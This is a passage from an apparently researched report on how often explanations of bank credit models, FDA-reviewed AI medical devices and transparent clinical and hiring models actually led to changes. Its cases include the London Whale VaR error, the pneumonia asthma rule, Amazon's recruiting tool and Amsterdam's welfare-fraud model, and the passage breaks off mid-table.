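In 2023 Agus Sudjianto, who ran model risk management at Wells Fargo, and his colleagues published a paper on PiML, a free toolbox they had released the year before. The toolbox plots how each input affects a model's forecasts, searches for groups of cases on which the model performs badly, and tests how far the forecasts move when the inputs change slightly. A validator can use the search to find a group with poor forecasts, then use the plots to work out which input is causing the errors. Any repair would be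 only partly due to the explanation, because the search revealed the fault.

The paper demonstrates the toolbox on public example data, so it can't show how often a bank changed a model. The surveys can't show this either. They establish that many firms complete the first of the six steps between an explanation and a repair, which is producing the explanation, but the 81% of firms that use an explanation method could still be making very few changes to their models.

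### The London Whale

The best-documented failure of model validation was at JPMorgan Chase, nine months after SR 11-7 came out. Traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The press called one trader the London Whale because his positions were so large. The bank's task force report of January 2013 and a US Senate subcommittee's report that March, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, together describe what the model's reviewers knew and why they approved the model.

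The model calculated *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. With a 95% VaR of $100 million, a bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the traders' positions pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million, and managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, which cut the office's own VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The traders were well within their limit again, and by the end of March they had roughly tripled their positions since the start of the year, to $157 billion.

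JPMorgan's Model Review Group examined the new model before it went into use. The reviewers saw that staff ran it by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and warned that this was prone to error. They still approved it, on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but the office hadn't done so when the losses became public. The reviewers also accepted only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results well enough. The task force found some evidence that they had hurried because the office was pressing for approval, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

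The model's designer meant to measure how far a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but one of the spreadsheets divided it by their sum, which halved the result. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the spreadsheet gave 0.2/4.2, or about 4.8%, instead of 0.2/2.1, or about 9.5%. This made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The task force couldn't say exactly how much the error had lowered the VaR, partly because it might not have affected every instrument.

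In May 2012 the bank announced that it had gone back to the old model, which nearly doubled the office's average VaR for the first quarter, from $67 million to $129 million. This change is grade 3 on the effect scale, but the losses prompted it. The earlier warning about spreadsheets had led only to a promise to automate them, which is grade 1. A feature attribution would not have helped in either case, because reviewers could already read the rule in the spreadsheet. A reviewer who rebuilt the calculation independently would have had a good chance of noticing that the two versions gave different results.

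Finding the error might not have prevented the losses. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits between January and April 2012, and managers mostly responded by allowing the breaches or raising the limits. Even a perfect explanation of the VaR model would have gone to people who were already ignoring other warnings. The subcommittee also criticised the OCC, which had received reports of the breaches and the new model but had not questioned the sudden fall in VaR.

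### What supervisors have found and published

In January 2013, after JPMorgan's trading loss, the OCC and the Federal Reserve each issued a public order requiring the bank to improve its model risk management, among other things. Because the orders followed a loss, they provide little evidence of how validation performs when there hasn't been one. The CFPB's findings on car lenders came from routine inspections, but the bureau reported no case in which an explanation had exposed a faulty model.

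The European Central Bank has published something closer to a systematic count. Between 2016 and 2021, its Targeted Review of Internal Models examined models that 65 large banks used to calculate how much capital they needed. In 200 investigations, its teams recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings. The review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total that determines their required capital, by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total for the models reviewed. On the effect scale, these results count as many instances of grade 2.

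The banks had already validated these models themselves, so the review is also evidence of how much their own validators had missed or tolerated. The ECB sorted the shortcomings by topic, such as how a bank estimated its losses on defaulted loans, and not by whether investigators found them by reading documents, examining data or rerunning calculations. Most of the credit models were conventional statistical ones whose formulas the investigators could read in full. The review therefore supports giving independent experts full access and the power to impose corrections. It is much weaker evidence on whether a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model would have achieved the same.

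The totals also can't be read as counts of rejected models. More than 5,000 shortcomings in 200 investigations is an average of over 25 per investigation, and a shortcoming might be anything from a missing document to an estimate that understated losses by half.

### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

To calculate how often explanations change bank models, a researcher would need to know how many models validators reviewed, how many had a serious fault, which check found each fault and what the bank did next. Banks keep most of this in confidential validation reports. US law makes formal enforcement orders public, but examiners usually deliver criticisms privately, in notices called Matters Requiring Attention, which agency rules forbid banks from publishing without permission. People rarely discuss even general conversations with supervisors on the record. Sources for CNA's *Exclusive-US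 bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described what examiners were asking about AI but refused to be identified because the discussions were private.

Some effects of validation leave no record even inside the bank. A developer who expects a difficult question may drop an input before submitting the model, and a validator may point out a mistake informally. If the final report describes only the corrected version, validation will appear to have found nothing. A bank may also record a trivial gap in the documentation as a formal finding, because examiners like to see evidence that validators challenged the model. A count of findings could therefore understate or overstate the effect of validation.

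Public cases are no substitute, because they become public through large losses. A validator who stopped a model like JPMorgan's in 2012 would have prevented the loss that prompted an investigation. "Calculating a base rate from the record" discusses the missing denominator, which affects every rate in this field. Counts of Matters Requiring Attention may also become harder to compare over time, because the OCC and FDIC have new standards for issuing them (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*). A fall in their number after 2026 therefore wouldn't show that banks' models had improved.

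### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick, the previous threshold was $1 billion. The guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

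SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. The Federal Reserve states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote still allows action against violations of law and unsafe practices that stem from poorly managed models. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this slightly by stating that non-compliance "alone" won't bring criticism. An examiner who finds an unvalidated credit model would therefore have to argue that using it was unsafe or unlawful. Under the old guidance, she could more easily object to the missing validation itself.

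The new text still covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, but in much less detail. Orrick notes that it drops the earlier discussions of VaR back-testing and of verifying computer code, two checks that bear directly on what went wrong at JPMorgan. It also puts less emphasis on separating validators from developers. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. The London Whale case suggests that reviewers in the same department as the developers, though they can be rigorous, may find it hard to stay so when colleagues need a model quickly.

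Banks can also exclude more of their tools from model validation. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, which leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rules that aren't based on such theories. The definition would still cover JPMorgan's VaR model, which ran on spreadsheets but applied financial theory. It would exclude a loan officer's handwritten rules, even if the bank used them on every applicant.

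The Federal Reserve says that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. This makes sense for the tree program, because no economic theory predicts what several hundred trees should look like. But the wording presents interpretability and benchmarking as alternatives, so a bank could compare the program's forecasts with the old scorecard's without examining how the program reached them.

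Comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes also makes it easier to decide when the model needs correcting. The Federal Reserve says a model may need adjustment or redevelopment when its outputs persistently differ from real outcomes by more than the bank's own thresholds. A bank can decide in advance, for example, to rebuild a model if defaults exceed the forecast by 25%. There is no comparable threshold for an odd-looking attribution, so a validator who relies on attributions has to persuade others that the model needs correcting.

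### AI systems outside the guidance

The agencies excluded generative AI (which produces text and other content) and agentic AI (which takes actions) from SR 26-2 because both are new and changing quickly. Banks are to choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for assessing whether existing AI guidance is "fit for the future".

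In April the agencies also promised to request public comment on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. They had asked banks about AI once before, in March 2021 (ABA Banking Journal, *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning*, 2021). The FDIC has more recently sought comments that touch on AI, but these concern its inspections of banks' computer systems (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

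Supervisors are meanwhile examining banks' use of AI. In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a guide for state examiners that covers the explainability of AI decisions affecting consumers, according to Mondaq's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework*. Sources told Reuters that by October the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks how they limit AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

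On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so it covers customer-service chatbots as well as more capable systems. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that the OCC doubts whether conventional validation is enough for systems that change often, depend on another company's model or give different answers to similar questions. The OCC mostly suggests testing how systems behave, with hostile inputs for example, and using controls that limit what a system can do or switch it off.

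Explanations still have a place in the OCC's framework. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into four tiers of risk, based partly on whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as adverse action notices. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier, where a bank might apply stricter controls and more independent validation. A bank that used a language model to refuse car loans could thus be asked how well it can explain the refusals, and a bad answer might lead to limits on the system's use. But Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do, and creates no new obligation to do it.

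## Explainability in the review of AI medical devices

A company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI diagnostic software in the United States. Like a bank's validators, FDA reviewers can ask for more data and restrict or reject a product, but unlike them, they don't work for the company that hopes to profit from it. If they objected to how a model reached its outputs, the result could be grade 2 or 3 on the effect scale before any hospital had bought the software.

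### Three routes to market

Most AI medical devices go through the FDA's *510(k)* route. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale and shows that its own product is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The FDA cleared 222 AI software products this way from 2015 to 2020, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025).

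A device with no equivalent on the market can take the *De Novo* route if its risks are low or moderate. The manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, and later products can then claim equivalence to it. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, took this route in 2018. It was the first AI system to diagnose patients without a doctor reading the image. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it correctly identified about 87% of those with the disease and about 90% of those without it.

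*Premarket approval* is for the highest-risk devices and requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Strictly speaking, the FDA "approves" only these devices and "clears" those that go through 510(k).

The 510(k) route gives a manufacturer little incentive to add an explanation. If the older device gives the doctor a yes or no without an explanation, a new one that does the same is equivalent in that respect. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that clinical evidence has a similar problem, because each device with weak evidence can become the standard for the next.

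### What a reviewer receives

Suppose a company has built software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Its main evidence will be a test on 400 scans that the model has never seen, 100 of which show a bleed according to a panel of radiologists. If the software flags 90 of those 100, its sensitivity is 90%. If it also flags 24 of the other 300, its specificity, the share of scans without a bleed that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 92%. The reviewer can compare these figures with those of the older device and estimate how the software would perform in a hospital. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 have a bleed, it would flag 45 of the 50 and about 76 of the others, so a little over a third of its alerts would be right.

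The company also sends documents about the software. FDA (2023) recommends that they include a description of the software, its requirements, a risk assessment, test records and a list of known bugs. A draft guidance from January 2025 adds details specific to AI, such as the model's inputs, architecture, training data and results for different groups of patients. A reviewer can learn a good deal from these documents about how the company built the model, but not necessarily why it flags one scan and not another.

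That could matter if the model had learned a shortcut. Suppose many of the bleeds in the training data came from patients who already had a drainage tube in the skull, and the model learned to detect the tube. If the test scans came from the same hospitals, the software would still score well. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, might highlight the tube and reveal the shortcut. The company could also find it by calculating sensitivity separately for patients with and without tubes, but somebody would first have to suspect the tubes. However, a tube often lies close to the bleed, and a blurred patch of colour over both would not show which one the model had used.

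The FDA encourages companies to tell users about their models but doesn't require an explanation of the model's reasoning. In June 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The principles call for clear information on a device's intended use, development and performance, and on its logic "when available". They aren't binding, and a company whose model has no readable logic can still follow them.

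The emphasis on performance looks likely to continue with generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that produce text or other open-ended content. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on its clinical knowledge, safety and communication, and the company would then confirm that it works under realistic clinical conditions. The FDA acknowledges that many such devices rely on another company's model, and that errors are hard to trace because little is known about that model's training data and architecture. In response, it proposes examining the device's behaviour more thoroughly. The discussion paper sets no new requirements, though the head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the aim is formal guidance,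 according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

### What cleared imaging products show the doctor

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) checked what explanations AI imaging products offer. They selected the products that used deep learning from the FDA's categories for software that helps doctors interpret medical images. They found 140 clearances between January 2016 and October 2023, covering 104 products for 37 conditions, as some clearances were for new versions of the same product. Two researchers read the public summary of each product and recorded the product's purpose, what it displayed and whether it gave the doctor anything to support its prediction.

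Products most often offered no explanation. Those that did offer one usually marked a location, for example with a box around a suspicious area. Five products described their findings in words, such as calling a lesion round, and five gave a measurement, such as its size. One retrieved similar images from its training data for comparison. No product offered a *counterfactual explanation*, which for an image means changing it slightly until the prediction flips. A counterfactual for the head-scan software might show that it no longer reports a bleed once the tube has been edited out.

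Even these figures probably overstate how much the products explain. When software is sold to find lesions, the box it draws around one is its prediction. The box shows the doctor where to look, but not what made that area look suspicious. On the other hand, the researchers relied mainly on public summaries, which may leave out features that doctors see on screen. They also classified only what the doctor sees, so their count excludes any explanations that a company gave the FDA in confidence or that its engineers used to correct the model before applying.

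So many products lack an explanation in large part because of how the FDA defines its categories. Of the 104 products, 59% were *triage* devices, which move urgent scans to the front of the radiologist's queue, including all 14 products for bleeding in the head. The federal regulation that defines triage software excludes any device that marks or highlights a place on the original image, so the head-scan company's product would no longer fit the category if the company added a box around the bleed.

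This restriction is sensible, because the FDA doesn't want radiologists to treat a triage alert as a diagnosis. It has written to hospitals to remind them that triage software for blocked arteries in the brain can't rule out a blockage. A box drawn on the scan might also tempt a radiologist to look only there. But the restriction also gives companies a reason to explain less, since a company could save time and money by leaving out the location even if its model could supply it. The core study for triage software tests the software on its own, while software that marks lesions for a radiologist usually needs a more expensive study in which radiologists read the same scans with and without its help.

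### Few trials measure what happens to patients

The performance evidence also has large gaps. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 (1,059 of them in radiology). They looked for links to registered trials in the FDA's public summaries, searched for related publications, and found registered trials for only 34 devices (2.5%). They call these trials prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the results, but they list four as retrospective. In 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Three measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

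Three is best read as a minimum. The researchers could easily have missed a trial if it began after clearance or if the FDA's summary didn't give its registration number, and they didn't search systematically for unregistered studies. A device without a registered trial may still have been tested extensively. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a looser standard and found a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices, or 56%.

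Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't record whether the devices explained their outputs, so their results can't show whether explanations make devices safer. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, the paper's co-author Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez suggested that a radiology practice ask the seller about testing: the trial's registration number and main outcome, whether the patients in it resembled the practice's own, and who was left out. None of these questions is about how the device works, although explanations would seem more valuable to a hospital that can't learn whether the device helps patients.

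### Software that escapes review by showing its basis

In one part of American device law, an explanation can decide whether the FDA reviews a product at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some *clinical decision support* software, which advises health professionals about individual patients, out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, a piece of software must meet four criteria:

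1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

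FDA gives its current reading of these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that this guidance relies on the same statutory test as earlier guidance. The guidance isn't binding, and a developer can satisfy the fourth criterion in ways other than those it describes.

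For that criterion, FDA (2026) recommends that the developer state the software's purpose, intended users and required inputs. The developer should also describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should display the relevant facts and flag anything missing or unexpected.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests treatments for kidney failure. It lists the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and indicates whether any expected information was missing. A doctor can read the guidelines and check the suggestions against them, so the software isn't a device. In another example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites reads a patient's records and latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. The FDA would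 regulate it as a device because the doctor can't tell which information it considers, whether the developer tested it on independent and representative data, or which key variables influenced its recommendations.

Only the last of these objections requires something like a feature attribution. The developer could answer the others with better documentation of the inputs and data, without learning anything new about how the model works. The FDA applies the criterion regardless of how complex the software is, so a developer could in principle qualify with a model too large for anyone to read. The FDA thinks developers may in some cases need usability tests, which can show whether doctors understand an explanation but not whether it accurately describes the model.

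The FDA doesn't necessarily check that either. A developer can decide for itself that its software qualifies and sell it without an application. In credit and banking, an explanation gives an outsider a chance to object to a model, but here it removes outside review, and Congress relies on the doctor to catch mistakes. The section "Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors" covers how well doctors do that.

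The FDA recognises that an explanation is useless to someone with no time to read it. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, which the agency calls *automation bias*, and the tendency is stronger when they are in a hurry. The agency therefore considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, however good its explanation is. The guidance still classes an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a device. The section "How faults in deployed algorithms were found" discusses a sepsis predictor that many American hospitals used. Earlier guidance treated urgency mainly as a problem under the third criterion, and the January 2026 text removed most of that language, according to the National Law Review. Whether software counts as a device now depends more on whether a doctor has time to check its advice.

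The new guidance is also less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA used to expect a list of options, but it now doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. With no alternatives on the screen to compare, a doctor depends more on the explanation to notice a mistake.

The exemption may have changed many products. A developer might choose a simpler model to avoid the cost of an FDA application, much as a lender might avoid opaque models. No public register lists exempt software, so nobody can tell how many products qualified or what developers changed to qualify. Software that analyses images can't benefit, because it fails the first criterion whatever it explains. Since 78% of authorised AI devices are in radiology, the strongest legal incentive to explain a model doesn't apply to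 most of the market.

### Refusals, delays and restrictions

There appears to be no published case in which the FDA refused, delayed or narrowed the clearance of an AI device because the company couldn't explain its model. The mammogram example comes closest, but it is hypothetical, and the developer in it could still apply for clearance with good test results.

The lack of published cases is weak evidence that an explanation has never changed a review decision. The FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears, but files on refused 510(k) applications aren't normally public. A company that expects a refusal can also withdraw its application quietly. A reviewer can put an application on hold until the company answers her questions, and that correspondence is confidential too. If a reviewer's questions led the head-scan company to retrain its model, the public summary would describe only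 the retrained version.

There is some reason to think that FDA reviewers rarely hold up a product for lack of an explanation. The FDA's guidance on applications concentrates on testing and documents, and triage software reaches the market while displaying almost no explanation, which would be surprising if such delays were common. But this is an inference from what the FDA allows, and we can't estimate a rate from it.

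### Recalls

Faults found after a device goes on sale are better documented. A *recall* is the removal or correction of a marketed product that violates the law the FDA enforces, and companies nearly always carry it out voluntarily. On the effect scale, a corrected label might be only grade 1, a software correction is grade 2, and a withdrawal is grade 3.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events, and 43% of all events came within a year of clearance. Ren and colleagues followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8%) had been recalled.

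Many of these recalls may have had little to do with AI. The causes Lee and colleagues report include physical and biochemical hazards, which software can't create on its own. In Ren and colleagues' data, 14 of 664 standalone software products (2.1%) had been recalled, compared with 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment. The standalone rate is probably the better starting point for a question about explaining models. It probably misses some changes, though, because a company can correct its software in a routine update without calling it a recall.

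None of the recall studies records whether an explanation exposed the fault. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, using the recorded root causes of 162 recalls of AI devices cleared through 510(k). Software design was the cause of 68 recalls, or 42%, and another 37 were still under investigation. But the category "software design" doesn't show how a fault was found. An engineer might have found it by studying the model, or a radiologist might have complained that the measurements were off.

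Ren and colleagues also looked at the problems that users and manufacturers had reported. Among recalled devices, the most frequent problems concerned how people used the product (12 devices), followed by software (11) and outputs (10). The category "insufficient information" was associated with a higher risk of recall, but it refers to incident reports that lack detail, so the association doesn't show that unexplained models are more dangerous.

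Testing has a clearer association with recalls. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had been recalled, against 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues estimated that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty. Neither result proves that testing prevented faults, because careful companies may both test more and build better products. The size of the association is also uncertain. In Ren and colleagues' model, devices with missing information about studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of tested devices, with a plausible range from 0.84 to 3.52.

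Nobody seems to have made the same comparison between devices with and without explanations. McNamara and colleagues' list of 104 imaging products, the obvious starting point, is too short, because only about two of them would have been recalled at the rate for standalone software and about seven at Lee and colleagues' higher rate. A researcher would need to record what explanation, if any, each of the 1,357 authorised devices provides, and then separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of being a triage product that isn't allowed to have one.

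## Cases where reading a transparent model changed or stopped it

Regulators' records contain few decisions that clearly depended on an explanation. The best-documented examples come from teams that read their own models before relying on them. These teams could see the whole model and change it without anyone's permission, so their cases are a good test of what reading a model can achieve under favorable conditions.

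### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports the accuracy of the project's methods as *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5. On one set of records, neural networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results, scored 0.77. On a second set, of 14,199 patients, the networks scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

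Another method in the comparison was less accurate than the neural networks but produced rules that anyone could read. One rule said that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the networks, recalled in a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), that the team asked the project's doctors, who thought the rule was probably true of the data. Asthmatics notice trouble with their breathing early and get to hospital sooner, and doctors often send them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model trained on these records might therefore recommend sending asthmatics home, denying them the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

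The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but its weight for asthma was a single number, which the researchers could change by hand from negative to zero or positive.

The researchers found the asthma rule in the list of rules, not in a neural network. They inferred that the networks must have learned it too, since the networks had trained on the same data. They could have checked by giving a network the same patient with and without asthma, and they knew of ways to repair that one fault, such as retraining without asthmatics. But they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

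On the effect scale, the rejection of the networks is grade 3 and the correction to logistic regression is grade 2. Both resulted mainly from reading the rules. As with the unrecorded guarantors in the car-loan example, testing on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the fault, although a table of death rates by medical condition might have. However, the team rejected the networks as much because it had no way to check them for other faults as because the readable rules had revealed one alarming example.

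Refusing to use the networks also had a downside that nobody measured. On the first set of records, the networks ranked the patient who died as higher risk than the survivor in 86% of pairs, against 77% for logistic regression, so they might have identified some very ill patients who would have been sent home under the simpler model. The caution seems reasonable to me, but the published accounts don't show that it saved lives on balance.

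### How to read and edit an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of records two decades later with a more accurate kind of transparent model. A *generalized additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. Their version also includes some terms for pairs of inputs:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here E[*y*] is the probability of death and *g* converts it to log-odds. The constant *β*₀ sets the average risk, *f*ᵢ is the curve for input *i*, and *f*ᵢⱼ is the adjustment for a pair of inputs, which a reader can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor could look through all 46 curves and 10 heat maps in one sitting.

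For an 86-year-old with asthma and a temperature of 42°C, the model starts from a constant of about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. The age curve adds 0.35 and the temperature curve about 1. If the asthma curve subtracts 0.4 and the other terms cancel out, the total is −1.25, a risk of about 22%. If a doctor then sets the asthma curve to zero, the total rises to −0.85 and the risk to 30%. If she instead redraws the curve so that asthma adds 0.4, the risk is 39%. Neither edit changes the rest of the model, and because each curve averages zero over the training patients, deleting one doesn't raise or lower the forecasts overall.

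Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training, because other inputs can carry the same information. The pneumonia records also include wheezing, so a model without an asthma input might learn that wheezing lowers the risk, and a reader might not realise why. If the developers keep asthma in the data and edit its curve after training, the misleading pattern stays mostly in one place.

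Whoever edits the curve still has to guess how high it should be, because the records contain few asthmatics who went without prompt treatment. The original curve is wrong for a hospital deciding whom to admit, but an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care would want to keep it.

The new model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, and proposed removing or editing both curves if further investigation confirmed it. The 1990s team hadn't noticed either pattern, though its logistic regression probably contained both, as weights that anybody could have read. If so, the team corrected the one fault it had found through the rule list and left two similar faults in a model it had chosen for its transparency. These later discoveries are grade 0 because the paper doesn't report that anyone changed a model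 in use.

### A hospital team that read every curve

Doctors at the University Hospital in Münster made a more systematic attempt. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used records of 15,589 intensive care stays to predict which patients would die or return to intensive care within three days of leaving it. The team limited this additive model to 80 curves and 20 pair terms so that people could inspect it in a reasonable time.

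Two senior physicians and the model's developer then reviewed it together, having agreed beforehand on what would count as a problem. They discussed what each curve showed and removed those with serious enough problems. The final model had an AUC of 0.680, almost the same as the 0.681 of an 80-curve version built before the inspection. Gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.665, but the margins of error are too wide to tell which model is better.

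This is grade 2, and the change came from reading the model, since the doctors removed curves that the training method had selected as useful. It is also the closest case here to an ordinary success, with no scandal or dangerous discovery to make it famous. But the study used past records, so it doesn't show that any patient benefited. It also doesn't show that the doctors were right about each curve. A curve that looks implausible may reflect a real risk that doctors haven't recognised, and the unchanged accuracy shows only that removing the curves did little harm to the forecasts.

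### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's experimental recruiting software is a much better-known example, but the evidence that reading its models stopped it is weaker. Five anonymous people familiar with the project described it to Reuters (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms in past applicants' CVs. The software rated candidates from one to five stars. Most of the CVs it had learned from came from men.

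By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software wasn't rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat some of these terms neutrally, which is grade 2.

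The report doesn't say how anyone first noticed the bias. The team may have read the weights the models gave to particular words, in which case the models were transparent or nearly so. It may instead have compared men's and women's scores and then looked for the words responsible, or scored the same CV with and without the word "women's". The published details fit all three equally well, so even the edit can't be attributed entirely to reading the model.

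The edit was also only a limited fix. If each of the 500 models had one weight for each of the 50,000 terms, there were 25 million weights to check. Dastin's sources said Amazon couldn't rule out that the software would sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Verbs that male engineers habitually use are much harder to spot than the word "women's", and removing them all would also remove a lot of ordinary English.

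Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, after executives lost hope for the project. That is grade 3, but bias may not have been the only cause, or even the main one. Reuters's sources also said that data problems led the software to recommend unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs, and that Amazon shut the project down with results coming back "almost at random". Amazon would have had a commercial reason to abandon such a tool even if the software had treated men and women identically.

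It isn't clear how much the software had affected hiring by then. Amazon said recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon didn't dispute that they had looked.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam is a stricter test because the city set out to build a model that people could read. It began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand an applicant's bank statements or visit her home, so a false alarm does harm. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an *explainable boosting machine*, the same kind of additive model that the Münster team used. It had only 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets and number of past addresses but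 not gender or nationality.

Reading did change the design early on. In late 2021, city staff presented their plan to the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's objections led the city to cut the number of inputs and exclude some that could introduce bias, such as age, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). This is grade 2. But the council objected to the choice of inputs, which a city can also disclose for an opaque model. In March 2022 the council asked the city to drop the project, but the city continued.

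The city found the model's bias by counting mistakes. It ran Smart Check on nearly a year of past applications, and investigators checked the ones it flagged. The city then calculated the share of each group that the model had flagged wrongly:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
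| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

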